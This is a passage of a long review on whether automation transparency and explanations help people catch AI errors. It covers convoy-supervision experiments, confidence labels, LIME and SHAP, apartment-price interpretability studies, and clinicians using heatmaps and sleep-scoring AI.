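In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied complacency, which they measured largely by how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while doing other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes suggested a different route. One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the suggestion, the reason and how old that information was, such as one hour.

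In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not the alternative. Those who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the recommendation. Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues' own explanation is that the added line was ambiguous. This is more convincing than Bhaskara's explanation that participants had too much information, because one extra line is unlikely to overload anyone. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has cleared or that it has spread, and a participant who could not tell which may have found it easier to go along with the agent.

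The participants who saw only the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances but gave the system the lowest average ratings for trust and usability. As with the nuclear crews at Halden, users' approval was a poor indicator of whether the display supported oversight.

In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency. Differences between participants mattered more. When the agent gave its reasons, those who had described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the rest. The results suggest that an explanation is most useful when it gives the operator facts about the world that they lack. For example, "Dense fog ahead" explains the agent's choice and also tells the operator about the weather.

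### Showing how confident the machine is

A machine can also display how likely it is to be right. In the 2024 study, about half of the students saw each of the Recommender's plans labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right. The two labels appeared equally often, so the overall reliability was 75%.

The students did use the labels. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right, and took longer to decide. Their sensitivity was about the same under both labels. Overall, they performed no better than students who saw no labels. The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the bar graphs more closely and so make high transparency more useful, but they found no sign of this.

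The labels made people more or less willing to agree without helping them identify the bad plans. Whether such a shift improves decisions depends on how often the low-confidence advice is wrong. Here it was right 60% of the time, so accepting it was better than rejecting it. Over 100 missions, a student who accepted every plan would be right 75 times. A student who accepted only the high-confidence plans would be right 65 times, 45 by accepting those plans and 20 by rejecting the low-confidence ones.

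Rejecting low-confidence advice was a good rule in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), who gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

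Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest another reason for the mixed findings. Alarms with several grades of urgency have outperformed on-off alarms in experiments where people had a second task. A rough signal of when to check may be more valuable to someone who cannot check everything, and an operator with many vehicles is more likely to be in that position than a student with one decision on the screen.

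Displayed confidence can also be wrong, however it is labeled. If the machine does not account for the rain, its confidence estimate may not either. A supervisor who relaxes whenever confidence is high is then least likely to check the mistakes made with high confidence.

### Who decides how much to show

One way to cope with limited attention is progressive disclosure, in which the user first sees a simple explanation and can ask for more detail. Springer and Whittaker (2018) argue for it in *Progressive Disclosure*, drawing on two studies of the "E-meter", a program that rates how positive or negative a person's writing is. One version showed only an overall gauge, while the other also coloured each word according to its contribution. The 100 users in the first study expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested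 that the colours distracted them and undermined the simple theories they had formed about how the program worked.

The program was off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, so the colours revealed many questionable ratings. After the second study, Springer and Whittaker suggested that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, which hides potential errors while they form a working idea of the system. That may suit someone trying out an app, but it is poor advice for a supervisor, whose job is to find the errors. Progressive disclosure could still save an operator's attention if the first, simple layer includes the signs of trouble.

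Detail on request also assumes that operators know when they need it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose their own level of transparency while working with uncrewed vehicles. Greater transparency made their use of the automation more accurate, but free choice gave no better accuracy than a fixed setting. This result gives a designer little reason to leave the decision to operators, though they may like having the choice.

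People also differ in how well they can use extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports a vehicle-choice experiment with no, medium or high transparency. Attention control is, roughly, the ability to direct one's attention and process information effectively. Transparency improved accuracy for people with more of this ability but not for people with less. Under the user-centred account, the display should fit the user, which for some people may mean showing less information. An organisation could also select operators for this ability or train them to use the display.

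A more radical option is to keep the information but drop the recommendation, so that the operator has to think before choosing. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this by varying the two separately. People who received recommendations decided faster and more accurately, but were worse at telling whether the information on the display was accurate. People without recommendations seem to have scrutinised the information more closely, but having more of it significantly improved choices only when a recommendation came with it.

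Recommendations improve the average decision but weaken the scrutiny that oversight depends on. If a designer removes them, some of that scrutiny returns, but decisions become slower and less accurate, which may be unworkable for an operator with eight vehicles.

### Why the reviews disagree

In a review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding to workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite this review and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens as evidence that transparency can make the use of automation more accurate without requiring more time or effort. However, Rajabiyazdi statistically combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task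 performance on average.

These findings can all be correct, because Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded the direction of each effect, whereas Rajabiyazdi estimated the effects' average size and consistency. Suppose that seven of ten equally large experiments find a benefit and three find harm, with an average gain of 0.2 standard deviations. The trend looks favourable, but if the results typically differ from that average by about 0.43 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. Because that interval includes zero, ten results this varied are too few to establish a gain, though they do not show that transparency is useless.

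Results in this field vary a great deal. Mercado's participants caught many more errors with the fullest display, while Bhaskara and colleagues' participants caught fewer with greater transparency. In a simulated fishing task with autonomous systems, Bond found that more transparency overwhelmed participants and did not change their performance or situation awareness. The term "transparency" covers displays as different as a weather report, bar graphs and a statement of doubt, so the average effect across them does not predict the effect of any particular display.

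The reviews also measure different outcomes. Using advice accurately is only part of performing a task, which may also involve speed, fuel or a second job. Even overall accuracy gives little weight to catching the machine's errors when the machine is usually right. If it is right 75% of the time, a display that raises the correct rejection rate by eight percentage points raises overall accuracy by only two points, because only a quarter of the advice is wrong. The same gain in the hit rate raises accuracy by six points. If the machine were right 95% of the time, the same improvement in catching errors would add only 0.4 points, which would be hard to detect in an experiment.

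## Apartment prices: what an open model does for the person checking it

The bar graphs in the vehicle-choice task showed how a machine had arrived at one recommendation. On the model-centred account, seeing how a machine reached an output should help people tell when the output is wrong. Apartment prices are a convenient way to test this, because a pricing model can fit on one line and most people have some idea of what makes a home expensive.

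### Readable models and post hoc explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2021) describes two ways to make a model understandable. One is to build a model that is simple enough to read. It might be a point system that users can memorise, or a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of a case by a fixed number and adds up the results. A generalised additive model replaces the fixed numbers with curves, so a reader can see each feature's effect on its own graph. In some fields such models predict about as well as complex ones, but they tend to do worse in image and language processing.

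The other way is to keep the complex model and add post hoc explanations. Some of these identify the training examples that most influenced an output. Others find a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra income that would have got an applicant a loan. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature contributed to an output.

A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe it, whereas a post hoc explanation can.

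Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in 2016. It fits a simple model around a single case, x, in four steps:

1. Make many variants of the case by changing its features at random.
2. Run the opaque model, f, on each variant, z.
3. Give each variant a weight, π(z), that is larger the closer the variant is to x.
4. Fit a simple model, g, to these outputs. It is usually a linear model with few features.

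The fitted model is the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The squared term measures how poorly g approximates f, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. A common choice of weight is π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is the distance between z and x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

LIME does not describe how the model behaves outside that neighbourhood, and even inside it a straight line can mislead. Suppose a model adds $150,000 for a second bathroom and nothing for a third. For a two-bathroom apartment, a line fitted with equal weight to one, two and three bathrooms would give $75,000 per bathroom, which is wrong for both the second bathroom and the third. Changing σ or drawing a new set of random variants can also change the answer. Some variants may describe apartments that could not exist.

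SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and they share the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. With n features, the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. Imagine revealing the features one at a time. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins those already revealed, and the first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The share is therefore the average change over all orders, and the shares always add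 up:

prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

SHAP doesn't show how features work together. If a third bathroom adds value only in a large apartment, SHAP divides that joint effect between size and bathrooms, and the reader can't tell that the bathroom's value depends on size. The shares also depend on how the software fills in the unknown features. If it draws them at random from the data, it can create impossible apartments. If it draws them from similar apartments, a feature the model ignores can get a share because it is correlated with one the model uses.

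### An exact explanation of a bad price

An invented model shows a limit that LIME and SHAP share with readable models:

price = $100,000 + $900 × square feet + $150,000 × bathrooms

The average apartment in the data has 1,000 square feet and 1.5 bathrooms. The apartment for sale has 726 square feet and three bathrooms.

| Features known | Average prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | $1,225,000 |
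| Size only | $978,400 |
| Bathrooms only | $1,450,000 |
| Both | $1,203,400 |

Revealing the size lowers the prediction by $246,600, whether this happens before or after revealing the bathrooms. Revealing the bathrooms raises it by $225,000, again in either order. SHAP therefore gives:

$1,203,400 = $1,225,000 − $246,600 + $225,000

Because the model is linear, LIME without a complexity penalty would recover its coefficients, $900 per square foot and $150,000 per bathroom, and both explanations are exact.

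The price is still far too high. If each bathroom takes up 50 square feet, the three fill a fifth of the apartment. The model prices a one-bathroom apartment of the same size at $903,400, and few buyers would pay $300,000 more for two extra bathrooms in place of living space. In ordinary sales, extra bathrooms come with extra rooms, so the value the model learned for a bathroom doesn't apply here.

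The explanation cannot show this because it treats each feature separately. Three bathrooms contribute $225,000 whether the apartment has 726 square feet or 2,000. A person would more easily see that the combination is the problem on a plot of past sales by size and number of bathrooms, where this apartment would appear alone in a corner. Such a plot fits the ecology-centred account because it describes apartments, not the model.

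A reader of the formula could still find the flaw by considering what price the model would predict for a tiny apartment with many bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people do this.

### Four experiments with 3,800 people

The researchers based their model on real sales on New York's Upper West Side. Judging by its published predictions, it started at −$260,000 and added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. A second version used six more features, such as the distance to the subway. The researchers made the two versions' predictions agree, after rounding, for almost all the apartments in the test.

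In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated what apartments had sold for. Some saw the two-feature model and others the eight-feature model. Half of each group saw a "clear" version with the model's numbers visible, and the other half saw a black box that showed only which features the model used. This made four groups, and a fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so essentially only the model's presentation differed among the people who had one.

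After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million.

Participants who saw the clear two-feature model were better than everyone else at guessing its predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations. (This figure and those in the table were converted from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) But these participants did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where copying it would have made their estimates more accurate.

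When the model gave a bad price for an unusual apartment, people who could see how the model worked made estimates closer to that price than people who used a black box. The researchers had expected the opposite.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | How much closer a clear model kept people to the bad price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | – | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, near the US median | 0.34 |
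| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, warning | 403 | As above, with a warning on odd apartments | 0.00 |

The differences in the third experiment and in the warning groups were not statistically significant. In the other three rows they were.

One real apartment, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, had an actual price of $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. In the first two experiments, people without a model came closer to the true price than people with one, and a clear model led to larger errors than a black box. Yet people with clear models did not stay significantly closer to the model's price than people with black boxes. This may be because the researchers counted any distance from the model's price as a correction, even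 when the person guessed higher than the model. In the fourth experiment, they counted only distance in the right direction.

The third experiment also used a finer measure of influence, the weight of advice. This is how far a person moves their estimate after seeing the model's prediction, divided by the distance between their first estimate and that prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The group averages ran from 0.55 to 0.64, with no significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Calling the model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

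### Anchoring and overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people corrected the model's error less when they could see how it worked. The first is anchoring, which means staying too close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could read the two-feature model guessed high, because they knew it would add $350,000 per bathroom. Those with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses were lower and less accurate, but their final estimates corrected more of the model's error.

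The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and the clear model was at least as harmful as before. The effect can therefore occur without people anchoring on their own guesses, though anchoring may have contributed to it in the earlier experiments.

The other suggestion is information overload. A clear model puts more on the screen, so people may overlook the apartment itself. When people in the fourth experiment saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, the difference between clear and black-box models disappeared. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference fell from 0.35 to a non-significant 0.16.

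These results fit a problem of attention, but "overload" seems too strong a word. If the amount of information were to blame, people should have missed the error more often with eight visible numbers than with two. But the number of features had no strong effect on detection, and in the first experiment people with the clear two-feature model, whose estimates averaged $1.48 million, came closest to the bad price. Overload may explain why people who saw eight numbers were worse at simulating the model and slightly less accurate on ordinary apartments.

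Alternatively, a tidy calculation may make a price look justified. The warning would counter this as well as distraction, and without eye tracking or interviews, the experiments can't show whether people were distracted or persuaded. In the third experiment, people had already priced the odd apartment themselves, which would protect against both.

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, turn overload into a mathematical theory. In their model, a person's sense of control drifts up or down at a rate that depends on the amount of information, I:

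μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

The rate is positive when people have little information, but it turns negative beyond a threshold, and their sense of control then shrinks until they disengage. According to the theory, systems should give explanations when people have mental capacity to spare and withhold them when it runs low. So far the evidence for the theory comes from simulations and other people's studies. It also fits the apartment results poorly, because it predicts that overwhelmed people will follow the machine's advice less, and people with clear models followed its bad price more closely.

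The practical lesson from the warning is also limited, because the researchers knew which apartments were odd. They propose training a second model to detect unusual cases, but it would miss some, and people might be less careful whenever it gave no warning.

The clear model did help the researchers find its flaw. They noticed the large number beside "bathrooms" and used it to design the odd apartments. They had time, expertise and a reason to look for weaknesses, which suggests that readable models may help developers and auditors more than they help people judging one case after another.

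### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The apartment participants received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, so they earned nothing extra by catching an error. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such incentives matter. They describe overreliance as a strategic choice, though not always a conscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

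Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a check always reveals the right answer. Checking then gains 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average. If a right answer pays 1 cent, checking gains a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking gains only half a cent even when a right answer pays 50 cents.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one, showing the path to it as an explanation, and was right about 80% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, the path went through a wall.

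- Harder task: in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, highlighting the path made no clear difference. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance.
- Harder explanation: when the AI gave the same path as a list of written directions, people accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.
- Easier explanation: when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version.
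- Higher reward: people accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

These experiments show that explanations can help people catch errors, but their explanations were unusual. A path through a maze is a proposed proof that the exit is right, and anyone can test it against the walls. The walls are constraints of the task, so this too is close to the ecology-centred account. Checking the apartment model's arithmetic is also easy, but it would only confirm that the model calculated the bad price correctly. An explanation has to make it easier to check whether the answer is right, and checking the calculation often doesn't show that.

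The effect of rewards may depend on this too. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. They had advice from an AI that gave no explanations and was right on 28 of 40 images. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The group with more at stake took longer but accepted more wrong advice, a small to medium effect.

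People who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct first diagnosis when the stakes were low, but the estimates suggest that extra time made no difference when they were high. The results most likely differ from those for the mazes because a careful person can be certain about a path, whereas studying an ambiguous image for longer may only make someone more doubtful and lead them to defer to the AI. The study is small, though, and its bonus depended on overall accuracy, so it was unclear how much money each answer was worth.

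### Whether people read explanations

An explanation cannot make checking easier for people who don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation, while others saw either the most important data highlighted or SHAP values presented as a bar chart or a text.

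In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who got that far and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well, and it appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But other results also suggest that people paid little attention to the explanations. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

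This is a sensible way to save effort, but if the person and the AI make the same mistake, no disagreement will prompt the person to look more closely.

Texts and charts made people more likely to change their minds when the AI disagreed with them, sometimes to a wrong answer. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read texts switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. If we treat these figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.1, so these readers could barely tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience were harder to persuade and somewhat more discerning, with rates of 51% and 37% and a d′ of about 0.4.

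Across the whole study, people's accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so people would have done about as well by accepting everything it suggested.

### Average effects

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference to either comparison.

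Skill at the task mattered far more. In one set of experiments, people classified bird pictures with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55% alone and 69% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, a supervisor would benefit more from knowing about apartments than from knowing about the pricing model.

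In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers had AI agents repeat the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern held. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than alone, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. This time, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments that included explanations. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways.

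The two analyses may disagree because "explanation" covers different things. A language model can explain itself in its own words, whereas many of the earlier systems used post hoc methods. A larger gain over unaided people is weak evidence of better supervision, because people's scores rise when they accept more advice from a better AI, even if they catch fewer of its errors. An average that combines paths through mazes with tables of coefficients also reveals little about either.

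### Counting the right errors

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, rather than whether they trusted it. Most were from 2023 or later. Attempts to improve reliance succeeded in seven, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results are a poor guide to how trained supervisors such as clinicians would rely on AI.

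The studies also define appropriate reliance differently. Besides overreliance, Johnson used a stricter pair of measures that count only disagreements:

- relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps their own right answer ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

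These measures isolate the AI's influence, so they exclude cases where a person and an AI independently make the same mistake. A measure of human oversight should include those cases, because the person still fails to catch the error. A study can therefore report good self-reliance while missing the errors that people and machines share.

The stricter measures also require people to give a first answer, which can change how they behave. In the apartment experiments, the harm from clear models disappeared when people priced every apartment before seeing the model. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it. An organisation that relies on results from such experiments would have to ask its own supervisors for a first answer too, and accept the extra time this takes.

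## Clinicians checking medical AI with and without explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help clinicians catch a medical AI's errors, partly because clinicians see explanations in very different situations. Some study a model at length before a hospital adopts it, while others glance at a coloured X-ray as they diagnose a patient. Clinicians have years of training and their mistakes can harm patients, so they should be better at using explanations to catch errors than the people who priced apartments in the online experiments, who had no special training and lost nothing by making a mistake.

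### The asthma pattern in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, but the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients. Another model in the project, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

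Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the link the model had learned between asthma and lower risk was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that had kept asthma patients alive. The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they could not know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead.

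Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalised additive model, in which every feature has its own curve:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Here p is the patient's probability of dying, β₀ is a baseline, and each f turns one feature into a risk score. The team also added terms for ten pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and drew each pair as a coloured grid. Together with the graphs for the 46 single features, this made 56 graphs, few enough for an expert to look through. The model predicted slightly better than random forests and logistic regression. Its area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

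All the curves share one vertical scale, and a score below zero lowers the predicted risk. A doctor can therefore easily see that the asthma graph dips below zero, and knows that this is wrong as a guide to who needs a hospital bed. Suppose the dip is −0.3 (an invented figure). A patient at the baseline score of −2.2 has a predicted risk of dying of about 10%, which asthma would lower to 7.6%. An expert can delete the asthma term, which returns the risk to 10%, or redraw it at +0.3, which raises the risk to 13%. Neither change affects the other terms. A neural network has no single part that someone could edit in this way.

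The curves also revealed a problem in the data. The heart rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute. When the researchers investigated, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered every normal rate as zero.

The asthma pattern is a weak test of whether readable models reveal unknown dangers, because the researchers had known about it for twenty years. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. These patterns are better evidence, because the 1990s project had not noticed them. In a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana suggests that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, without anyone realising.

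The team suspects that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but the curves show only correlations and cannot confirm this. Retraining the model with different features would also change the curves. An expert who sees a suspicious dip still has to find out what caused it. The team also did not measure how many dangerous patterns experts overlook. Missed patterns could be a serious problem in larger models, such as the paper's second example, which predicts hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms.

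### Where an image model is looking

An X-ray has no named features such as asthma, only pixels. The usual explanation for an image model is a saliency map, or heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. In the simplest version, the colour of pixel xᵢ depends on how much the model's output f would change if that pixel changed slightly:

saliency of pixel i = |∂f ÷ ∂xᵢ|

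These maps tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to each of many copies of the image and averaging their maps. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where each value summarises a whole patch of the image, so its highlights are smooth but coarse.

All these methods show which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not why. A bright patch on a lung might mean that the model detected an infection there, or that it mistook an old scar for one.

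### Three biased models and 457 clinicians

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the study read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw the patients' laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

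The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that 226 of them saw heatmaps along with the AI's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions. Everyone diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. Each clinician encountered one of three biases, which a copy of the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, sets out:

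- Heart failure: the model always rated it highly likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- Pneumonia: the model always rated it highly likely if the patient was 80 or older.
- COPD: the model always rated it highly likely if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

The heatmaps for these predictions highlighted irrelevant features of the X-ray, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

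Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from that baseline.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 (about 76%) | +4.4 (about 77%) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (about 62%) | −9.1 (about 64%) |

Healthcare Dive also puts the benefit of explanations at 2.3 points. Apart from rounding, this is the difference between the two biased conditions, and it was not statistically significant. Even if the effect is real, the heatmaps restored only about a fifth of the accuracy lost because of the biased model.

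Most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. One would expect this if clinicians accepted the biased models' false diagnoses. Heatmaps did little to change this loss.

### Why the highlights raised no alarm

The researchers had deliberately made the faulty explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. "This was surprisingly not the case," Jabbour told The Hospitalist.

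Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what a heatmap means, which is difficult. Someone who sees a highlight over the bones has to work out that bone density reveals age and that the model is diagnosing pneumonia from age alone, neither of which the map shows. Pneumonia is also common in old people, so the prediction itself would have looked reasonable.

Clinicians may also have good reason to ignore a misplaced highlight. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed saliency maps for a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights, some in the wrong place. On a measure of how well the maps matched what the radiologists considered relevant, average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.41 out of a possible 1.

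If maps often stray when the diagnosis is right, a stray map is weak evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80 patients out of 100 correctly, and its map strays for all 20 wrong diagnoses and for half of the right ones. Of the 60 stray maps, 40 would accompany right diagnoses. If a clinician rejected the AI's diagnosis whenever the map strayed, two-thirds of the rejected diagnoses would be right.

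A clinician who recognised from the heatmap that the model had a bad reason for its answer would still not know whether the patient had pneumonia. They would have to go back to their own judgement, which was right 73% of the time, so even a perfectly understood heatmap would at best return them to roughly that accuracy.

Other experiments with heatmaps have been similarly disappointing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and practice could explain it, because the surgeons went through the conditions in that order.

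In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each of several types of explanation. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The best type, a box around the suspicious area with a written report, still led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. The ranking is rough because there were so few cases per type.

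### Sleep scorers with opaque and transparent help

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025). Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep, visible in the brain's electrical activity. Professional scorers mark where each one begins in an overnight recording, and clinicians use the number per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Eight scorers took part in the study, all with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics.

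An AI model marked stretches of the recording where an arousal probably began. Its developers had tuned it to miss as few arousals as possible, so it also flagged many false ones. With opaque assistance, scorers saw only the marked stretches. With transparent assistance, they also saw the model's confidence at each moment, the threshold above which it flagged an event, and plots of the data that had influenced it most.

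With each kind of assistance, scorers marked one recording with the AI's suggestions shown from the start, and marked another in full unaided before going over it again with the AI as quality control. The four recordings came from different patients, and the order varied between scorers.

Kraft and colleagues compared the results with the clinical annotations on which they had trained the AI. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked events that are real) and recall (the share of real events that the scorer marked):

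F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They divided each scorer's F1 by the AI's F1 on the same recording, because some recordings are harder than others. The table gives the averages.

| | Scorer with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the start, opaque | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Quality control, opaque | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
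| Quality control, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Transparency raised the ratio by about 30% when clinicians used the AI for quality control, which was statistically significant, and by 8% when they used it from the start, which was not. Timing alone had no significant effect on the ratio. However, quality control brought the total number of arousals, which matters more for the diagnosis, much closer to the clinical annotations, while transparency made no significant difference to that total.

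The 30% figure probably overstates the benefit. The scorers' own F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.59, or about 13%. The rest of the gain came from a smaller denominator, because the AI did worse on the recording used for transparent quality control. When scorers had assistance from the start, their F1 was lower with the transparent version. All eight scorers worked on the same recording in any one condition, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of transparency from differences between the four patients.

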